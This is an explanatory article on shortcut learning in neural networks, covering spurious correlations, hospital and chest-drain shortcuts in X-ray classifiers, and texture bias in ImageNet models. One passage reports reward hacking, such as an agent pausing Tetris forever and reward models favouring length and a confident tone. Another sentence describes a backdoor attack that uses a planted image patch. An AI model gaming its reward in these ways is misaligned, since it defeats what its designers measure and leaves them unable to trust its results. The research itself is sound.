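# Shortcut learning and spurious correlation in neural networks

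## What a shortcut is and how it differs from the intended solution

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model reaches the right answers through a rule that its designers did not intend, and that stops working when conditions change. The usual example is a program that tells cows from camels in photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand, so a program that responds only to the ground will score well, but it will label a cow on a beach as a camel. Engineers have met the same problem in medical imaging, language processing and agents that learn from rewards. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues brought these cases under one name and proposed definitions that much later work builds on.

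### Training, testing and groups

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed set. When the classifier is a neural network, its behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values, the parameters. Engineers set them by training. They collect examples with known labels and choose a loss function, a formula that gives a high number for a bad prediction and a low number for a good one. An optimisation algorithm then changes the parameters in small steps so that the average loss over the training examples falls. This ordinary procedure has the name empirical risk minimisation (ERM). In symbols, it looks for

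$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a photograph, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. The formula contains nothing about how the network should get from photograph to label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, point out that a tail or a pair of ears has no special standing for a classifier beside any other equally predictive feature.

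All layers of a network except the last turn the input into a list of numbers called the representation. Each number is a feature, which might respond to fur, a curved outline or green ground. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. With two classes, the prediction is the sign of $b+\sum_f w_f f(x)$, where $w_f$ is the weight of feature $f$ and $b$ is a constant. A representation can therefore contain the animal's shape even if the last layer gives that feature almost no weight.

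Developers usually test a trained network on examples they set aside at random before training. These examples come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions, so the test is called an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test. A good score rules out mere memorisation, but several different rules may produce that score. To tell these rules apart, developers need an out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data. This difference is called a distribution shift.

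Suppose a data set holds 100 cows, 90 of them on grass, and 100 camels, 90 of them on sand. The table gives the results of the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel".

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| Cows on sand | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Camels on sand | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| Camels on grass | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All photographs | 200 | 180 | 90% |

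A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the shortcut feature, here the ground. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. For this rule it is 0%, but average accuracy is still 90% because the two failing groups are small. In *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) write the corresponding loss as $\max_g \mathbb{E}[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\mid g]$, the expected loss in the worst group $g$. ERM instead minimises the average loss over groups, weighted by group size.

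A rule that uses the animal's shape instead might be right for 85% of the photographs in every group, since some animals are far away or half hidden. It is five points less accurate than the ground rule on average but 85 points more accurate in the worst group. Combining the two features gives no improvement over the ground rule if mistakes about shape are independent of the ground. When the shape looks like a cow's and the ground is sand, the odds that the animal is a cow are (0.85/0.15) × (0.10/0.90), or about 0.63, which is a probability of 39%. The best combined rule therefore answers "camel". It follows the ground whenever the two features disagree, so its accuracy is also 90% on average and 0% in the worst group.

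An environment, or domain, is a part of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital or one region. It normally contains all the labels, but the link between ground and animal may be stronger in one environment than in another. A rule that labels animals on grass as cows and animals on sand as camels is right half the time in a region where half the cows stand on sand and half the camels on grass. Its accuracy falls to 10% where nine in ten cows stand on sand and nine in ten camels on grass.

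### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

Many papers use "spurious correlation" and "shortcut" as synonyms, but it is useful to distinguish them because the first is a property of data and the second is a property of a model. A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a feature and the label that need not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a learned decision rule that works on data like the training data and fails when a spurious correlation no longer holds. The feature it relies on is the shortcut feature, and the feature the designer meant the model to use is the core feature. The cow photographs contain the spurious correlation regardless of which model is trained on them, but a network that classifies them by shape has not learned the shortcut.

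Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, make the same distinction and ask where the correlations come from. Some exist in the world. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so a larger random sample of photographs would contain the same correlation. Others come from how people gather the data. For example, one photographer might supply all the waterbird pictures and sign every one, a correlation that better collection would remove. People also plant correlations on purpose. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training images that carry a small coloured patch and a chosen label, so that the trained model gives that label to any image with the patch.

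Statisticians use "spurious" differently, for a correlation without a causal link. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight, which both vary with the phase of the moon although neither causes the other. This correlation is stable, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. In machine learning, a correlation becomes a problem when it is likely to stop holding.

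### Stars, moons and four sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment. Each image contained a star or a moon. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. They trained a standard fully connected network with three layers to classify the images. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when position no longer matched the category, because it had learned to use location and ignore shape.

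Location is not an especially crude cue here, because the network had to combine horizontal and vertical position to separate stars from moons. Nothing in the training images marks shape as the better answer, since both rules fit every image. The preference for shape comes only from the people who set the task. The shortcut also depends on the architecture, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, would by design not have taken it.

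The survey uses this experiment to classify decision rules into four nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer star whenever there is a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. The second set contains the rules that solve the training data. Some of these overfit, giving correct answers for the training images but wrong ones for new images of the same kind. The third set contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test. For stars and moons, these include rules based on location, shape and the number of white pixels, which differs because the moons are smaller. The innermost set is the intended solution, which also works on o.o.d. tests. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail the o.o.d. test. Testing with shapes in random positions exposes the location rule, and testing with random sizes would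 expose the pixel-count rule.

Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. The first is the data, in which incidental features can predict the label. Cows graze on grassland, so grass predicts cows, and one network labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a larger data set does not solve this, because even very large and varied collections contain systematic biases. The second source is discriminative learning, which trains a model only to tell classes apart. Such a model can rely on any feature that is sufficient to distinguish cows from other classes, without representing what else makes up a cow. In extreme cases, a network's decision depends on a single predictive pixel. The same mechanism leads image networks to rely on texture. Which sufficient feature a network learns depends on the architecture, the data,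 the loss function and the optimiser, and networks tend to learn the easiest one.

Shortcut learning makes networks generalise in unintended ways, rather than simply fail to generalise. For example, standard networks classify certain abstract patterns as "guitar" with high certainty, though the patterns look nothing like the photographs they were trained on.

### Rats, examinations and Morgan's Canon

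Animals and students also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats used the smell of paint to find their way through a maze, though they seemed to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, which rats see poorly. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the ability disappeared. In a hypothetical classroom example, Alice spends weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob memorises the chapter. Bob gets the better grade on a multiple-choice exam that tests recall of how many elephants Hannibal had, but Alice would probably have done better on an essay question.

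In both stories an observer sees good performance and infers the ability that a human would normally need for it. Comparative psychologists guard against this inference with Morgan's Canon, the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. The survey adapts the rule to machine learning: researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability, such as understanding a scene, when shortcut learning adequately explains its score. Researchers can check this by running a baseline that cannot have the ability, such as a program that answers questions about a film without access to it. If the baseline does well, the data set does not measure the ability its name suggests.

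Careless use of the canon can lead to what Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a strategy unlike the human one cannot be genuine competence. In their example, a network that has a general algorithm for addition is competent even if no human adds that way, whereas a lookup table of memorised sums is not, because it has no answer for a new sum. This is compatible with the definition of a shortcut, provided that a strategy counts as a shortcut because it fails on new data and not because it seems strange.

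Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. It must have a clear distribution shift. It must have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out, for example, testing a photograph classifier on white noise. And most current models should struggle with it. The last condition is practical advice about where to spend effort, but a test chosen because models fail it can't be used to estimate how often models fail in general use. Such a test also goes out of date. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in language, looked hard until language models began to do suspiciously well on it, and researchers then found that it contained shortcuts too.

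### Who decides what was intended

The word "intended" is the weak point of the definition. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but add that people usually have clear expectations. To test how clear those expectations are, Bell and Wang read 287 machine learning papers and recorded the reasons given for treating a correlation as spurious. They found failure to generalise in 126 papers, irrelevance to the task in 104, social harm in 80, unlikeness to human reasoning in 53, and the textbook criterion, causation, in only 12. Some papers gave several reasons.

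These reasons can conflict. A medical network that detects a real sign of disease that no doctor uses is unlike a human but may generalise perfectly well. Relevance depends on the labels available. In a photograph of an angler holding a tench, the angler is irrelevant only because the data set has a label for the fish and none for him. Generalisation looks more objective, but it depends on which new data are meant, and Bell and Wang note that papers rarely specify this. No rule works on all data, so without a specified target every correlation would count as spurious. Steinmann and colleagues similarly note that if the task were to recognise habitats instead of birds, the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one.

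The concept of a shortcut is still meaningful, but whether a model uses one depends on the task and the conditions of use. Once a developer specifies both, experiments can test whether the model's rule fails under those conditions.

### Adversarial examples and reward hacking

The survey applies the term widely, and two of its extensions are debatable. One is to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a tiny, deliberate change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give a wrong answer. The main argument for counting these as shortcuts comes from Ilyas and colleagues. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then relabelled the image with that class, so nearly every label in the new set looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on this set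 still classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by chance. Accuracy was 43.7% when they chose the false class by a fixed rule, so that the visible content systematically indicated the wrong class. The invisible changes must therefore carry features that predict the class. Ilyas and colleagues call these features non-robust, meaning that they are useful on natural images but easy for an attacker to reverse.

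Adversarial examples can fit the description of a shortcut, because the network relies on a predictive feature nobody intended and fails when that feature changes. But the correlation holds on ordinary test images and breaks when someone deliberately breaks it, whereas a network that recognises cows by their usual background can fail on an ordinary photo of a cow on a beach. Some adversarial examples also don't depend on predictive features at all. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separate those that manipulate such features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular trained network. They compared ordinary attacks with attacks designed to fool one network but not its identically trained copies. Under small random crops, rotations and colour changes, the ordinary examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time.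 The non-transferable ones kept it 3.9% of the time and mostly reverted to the true label. Such a bug doesn't come from a correlation in the data, so it is not a shortcut. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, favour another cause, interference between features that a network packs into too few dimensions, and report that the field has no consensus. Geirhos and colleagues wrote that shortcut learning explains adversarial examples "at least partly", and that caution still looks right.

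Reward hacking is the other extension. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and sometimes it collects the reward without doing the job. The survey's example is a program that paused Tetris for good to avoid losing. This resembles a shortcut because the system does well on what its designers measured without doing what they wanted. But the Tetris program fails on the game it trained on, during training, without any distribution shift. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 such anecdotes, describes solutions that satisfy "the letter of the task" but miss its purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these failures, where the reward is at fault, from cases where the specification is correct but the agent still learns a wrong goal, one that gives good results in training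 and bad results in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction, but allows that a badly chosen reward can produce similar failures if it works in training and breaks down elsewhere. Unlike the Tetris pause, goal misgeneralisation is a shortcut in the full sense.

The wide use of "shortcut" is easier to justify when the reward comes from a trained network. Developers of language models often train a reward model on human judgements of which answer is better, then train the language model to score highly on it. According to *DynaCF* (2026), reward models pick up cues such as length, formatting and a confident tone, and further training against these models amplifies the error. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) treats reward hacking as shortcut learning in the reward model. That is reasonable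 for learned rewards because, unlike a hand-written reward with a loophole, a reward model has training data, and the data contain a spurious correlation.

### Formal definitions and newer surveys

Several authors have tried to define the problem without the word "intended". Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part and a spurious part and state two conditions:

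$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means independence, and the bar means "given". In training, the spurious feature adds information about the label $y$ even when the core feature is known, but in deployment it adds none. The cow example satisfies both conditions. When the shape feature, which is 85% accurate, indicates a cow, the probability of a cow in the training data is 98% on grass and 39% on sand. In a region where the ground has no link to the animal, the probability is 85% on either.

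The definition is exact, but it leaves out some obvious cases. If shape determined the label in every photograph, the ground would add no information even in training, so it would not count as spurious. This is true of the stars and moons example, yet the network still learned the shortcut. The definition also leaves out cases where the correlation reverses. If most cows in deployment stand on sand, and shape is still an imperfect guide, the ground still helps predict the label, but in the opposite direction. The second condition then fails, even though the network does worse than before.

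The application in the same paper shows how to decide what is relevant without relying on subjective judgment. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the values without changing their order does not affect how the algorithms behave. Yet stretching reduced the model's $R^2$, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot affect scored 0.45 with and without it. Here the way the algorithms work determines what is irrelevant, but few tasks with photographs or text have such a clear criterion.

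Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, define a shortcut feature relative to another feature. They take pairs of examples on which the two features conflict and compare how often the model puts both examples in the same class with how often they belong in the same class. Suppose shape determines the label but the model classifies by the ground. It wrongly separates two cows on different ground and wrongly groups a cow with a camel on the same ground. Their measure of shortcut bias is then 1, its maximum, while a model that classifies by shape scores 0. This definition handles the stars and moons, but it is also very inclusive. They prove that if a core feature exists, any model with accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has a shortcut feature relative to it, because the notion of a feature is so loose that the model's own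 pattern of mistakes can count as one.

The newer surveys also disagree about definitions. Jiang and colleagues call an attribute spurious when it is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious, as in the star-and-moon training set, where location always predicts the correct label.

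Both surveys also sort the methods for dealing with shortcuts. Jiang and colleagues group them by stage of work: changes to the data, changes to how the model forms representations, corrections to a trained model, and specialised methods for unusual settings. Steinmann and colleagues put detection before mitigation, because many mitigation methods require the shortcut to be known already. The detection methods they describe compare a model's performance across examples, alter the input, inspect explanations of the model's output or analyse causes. Some of these show a domain expert what the model relies on, and the expert decides whether it is a shortcut. The automatic methods rely on an assumption instead of an expert, typically that networks learn shortcuts early or that a few training examples lack them.

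## Chest X-rays: networks that recognised the hospital

Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients and how staff position people for the scan, and these differences leave traces in an X-ray. If one hospital has far more cases of a disease than another, the traces predict the disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed that a network trained to detect pneumonia uses such traces to predict it. They wanted to test whether such networks work at hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and knew of no earlier study that had tested this in radiology.

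### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| Hospital system | X-rays | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University Network for Patient Care | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate has two likely reasons. Most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that turned its written reports into labels also counted pneumonia when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

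They trained a standard convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. They held back a fifth of the patients at each of these sites for testing and used the Indiana images only as an outside test. They measured performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the network gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

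| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at a single site did significantly worse at the other large site. Their drops at Indiana were not statistically significant, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so a real drop could easily go unnoticed. The score of the network trained on both sites did fall significantly at Indiana, from 0.931 to 0.815.

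That network also scored much higher on the pooled test set than on either half of it. This is possible because the pooled AUC includes comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, which a network can get right by recognising the hospital. These comparisons are the most common, since about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861. The odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high for an image from Mount Sinai as for one from NIH.

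A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

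Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient images from its emergency department images without error in 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia rates differed here too, at 41.1% for inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department.

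None of this proves that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. To test that, Zech and colleagues built five data sets, each with 20,000 patients, half from each large site, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sites.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on both sites pooled | AUC at Indiana |
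|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in disease rates grew, the network did better on the pooled i.i.d. test and worse at Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise, with overlapping confidence intervals, but the gap between the pooled and Indiana scores was significant in all four unbalanced data sets and absent in the balanced one. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the shortcut.

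### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on data in which all the positive images came from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so an image's source revealed its label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 (Allen School, 2021). Their first data set combined 408 positive images, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with the 112,120 NIH images as negatives. For the second, they took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer spurious correlations.

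DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each data set and tested them on both. For networks trained on the first, the AUC fell from 0.992 on new images from the same sources to 0.76 on the Spanish data. For networks trained on the Spanish data, it fell from 0.995 to 0.70, so that data set's more careful design had not helped. They also checked other explanations for the drop, but simpler models did no better, and the gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

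The researchers made saliency maps, which score each pixel's influence on the prediction, to find out what the networks relied on. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows printed on the images, the image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. This network changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders.

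Finally, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimate for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size raised it more. The positive image's estimate fell only to about 99%. The swap shows that the marker influenced the output for these images, but a single pair can't show how much of the network's overall accuracy came from markers.

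### The drain that treats a collapsed lung

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH images to detect 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labelled the drains in the test set. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

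The overall figure looked good because 80% of the cases had a drain, which meant those patients had already received treatment. The network did worst on the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because a pneumothorax can kill if left untreated.

The difference in AUC is not conclusive by itself, because patients with drains might also have had larger, more visible collapses, and the study did not remove drains from images to check. The study also tried to find the problem automatically, using an algorithm that grouped the pneumothorax images by the features the network had computed from them. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% of those in the group with few errors. The same procedure found no useful division in a collection of bone X-rays, although the researchers already knew that the network did worse on some kinds of abnormality there.

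### What outside tests and explanations can miss

The main advantage of testing at an outside hospital is that it requires no guess about what the shortcut might be. If the score drops, something the network relies on has changed, although the cause may also be a different way of labelling the disease. The training data must include nothing from the test hospital. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) warns that ordinary cross-validation on pooled data, in which each part of the data serves as the test set in turn, puts data from the test scanner into every training set.

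An outside test also misses any shortcut that works at both hospitals. Drains accompany collapsed lungs wherever doctors use them, so a network that detects drains could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in patients who have just arrived in an emergency department and don't yet have a drain. Zech and colleagues raised the possibility that shortcuts could work across hospitals, and DeGrave and colleagues found signs of this in their data. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both new and old hospitals, and the two data sets shared some differences in how patients stood. Part of the remaining AUC of 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts too.

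Explanations of single predictions can reveal such a shortcut without images from a second hospital, by indicating what the network used. A saliency map, however, shows where the network is sensitive but not which property of that area matters. Bright lungs on the map could mean that the network detects disease, or that it detects how sharp the image is. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast alone could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 data set, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Someone looking at a saliency map would be unlikely to notice that a network relied on these differences. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can use cues that are not obvious to people.

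Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts a medical network has learned, so it is hard to say how often explanations miss one in X-rays. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, avoided this problem by planting known shortcuts in sound recordings. They paired five target sounds with background sounds, such as applause with laughter. For each pairing, they trained one classifier on recordings that included it and one on recordings that didn't. Four of the five classifiers trained with a pairing did significantly worse when the background sound was missing, which showed that they had learned the shortcut, while the one trained on dogs with ticking clocks had not learned it.

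The detection method silenced short stretches of each recording to find the parts that most affected the prediction. Six audio-language models described those parts in words, and a language model collected the descriptions that recurred. The method identified three of the learned shortcuts as laughter, male speech and speaking. For birds recorded in wind it gave only "continuous sound", which a person would have to investigate by listening. It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, or a planted sound for any classifier trained without the pairings. It listed "explosion" for one of the classifiers trained without the pairings, apparently because the audio models misidentified applause. Overall, the results are good for shortcuts that are distinct sounds with familiar names. The hospital traces that Zech and colleagues found across most of the image have no such name, and the experiment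 provides little evidence about them.

### Large pretrained models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on a broad collection of images, sometimes with the accompanying reports, and then adapt to particular tasks. The features these models compute from an image still contain information about the hospital it came from. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier, given only such features from chest X-rays, could identify the scanner's manufacturer among 15 with 85.7% accuracy and the institution among 37 with 46.6%. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a survey, describes a test of 20 models on tissue images from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped images more by centre than by biology.

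The survey adds that a representation can contain information about the hospital without that information affecting the diagnosis. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text relied on drains. With a linear classifier on top, its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This gap is much smaller than the one Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence either way. The comparison differs because the new groups also contain images without pneumothorax, and when every image in a group has a drain, the drain can't help to tell them apart. The drain labels are also poor. An automatic labeller had assigned drains to nearly half of the images without pneumothorax, and three of five images that the researchers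 inspected showed a drain despite being labelled "no drain".

Edited images give a more direct test. *RoentMod* (2025) modifies real chest X-rays and finds that leading networks trained on many diseases at once may rely on shortcuts. It attributes this to diseases often occurring together, which lets a network use one as a sign of another. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about a scan. A model that gives the same answer after the lesion is erased did not need the lesion to reach that answer.

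Models still show large drops in accuracy when tested on outside data. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 83 published studies in which almost half of the externally tested models lost at least a moderate amount of accuracy, and nearly a quarter lost a lot.

### Whether corrections hold at another hospital

The simplest correction is to balance the disease rates between hospitals before training. When Zech and colleagues did this, the gap between the pooled and outside scores closed, but they had to discard most of the images. The network trained on all the unbalanced data had a higher AUC at Indiana, 0.815 against 0.732 for the balanced one, even though the hospital was a much stronger cue to disease in its training data. A network with a smaller gap between inside and outside scores can therefore still perform worse at an outside hospital.

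Other corrections train the network to ignore a particular shortcut. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek and Erion (2020) trained a classifier to be insensitive to whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. It did better at an outside hospital than classifiers trained in the ordinary way or with earlier corrections. The 2026 survey of foundation models describes a similar method that made the hospital harder to recognise from the features of a tissue model called UNI. The AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. This shows that the hospital information was mostly unnecessary for the diagnosis, but not that the corrected model works better at a new hospital.

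Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive test across sites of age, sex and race as shortcut features, reported in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, some with ordinary training and some with corrections. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several corrections closed this gap on new Boston patients with little loss of AUC.

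The improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared fairness in Boston with fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of disease and patient attribute. In five of them, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. Overall AUC carried over well. The networks that stayed fairest at new sites were often those whose features contained the least information about age, sex or race. A developer without outside data could therefore measure this information to help choose between models.

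More recent work tries to state in advance which changes a correction can handle. *DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses shortcuts that arise from how patients enter a data set, for example when a clinic enrols older people with a disease and younger people without it. In exploratory tests that trained a model on one intensive-care database and predicted deaths in another, the method raised the AUC by about 0.035 over ordinary training in both directions. Its mathematical guarantee assumes that every site measures patients in the same way, so it doesn't cover differences between scanners.

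## Photographs: reliance on texture and background

Photographs of everyday objects allow more direct tests for shortcuts than X-rays do, because researchers can change an object's surface or surroundings and anyone can judge what the altered photograph shows. Most of this work uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and convolutional networks trained on it. Experiments on texture and background gave reasons to doubt the common view that these networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

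### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, compared how people and four networks classify images. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and outline drawings, which contain shape but almost no texture. This result was hard to interpret, because the networks had trained only on photographs and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of image. The researchers therefore made cue-conflict images, which still resemble photographs but combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

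To make one of the images, the researchers took a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin and applied style transfer. A trained network computes features of both pictures, and an algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its features match the cat's in layout and the elephant skin's in overall statistics, such as which features tend to occur together. The result has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled grey surface of an elephant. The researchers made 1,280 such images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, using only objects and textures that all four networks had classified correctly when shown separately.

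Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers converted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into the same 16 categories. If the answer was "cat" they counted a shape decision, and if it was "elephant" a texture decision. They ignored all other answers and calculated

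$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50's top prediction for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", and none of its top three predictions was a cat.

### Training without useful texture

Texture alone may be enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues cite BagNets, networks that combine evidence from small patches of an image but cannot use the arrangement of those patches. A BagNet with patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

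To make texture uninformative, the researchers built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This replaced the object's surface but mostly preserved its shape. After training on these images, the same BagNet design scored only 10.0% on them, while ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on the stylised images, so the rule it had learned failed once texture no longer matched the label. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, but this test was easier because the researchers had started its training from a network already trained on ImageNet.

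Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Since the architecture was unchanged, the texture bias must have come largely from the training data. The researchers also measured each network's top-1 accuracy and how well it worked as the backbone of an object detector on a different set of photographs.

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score (out of 100) |
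|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

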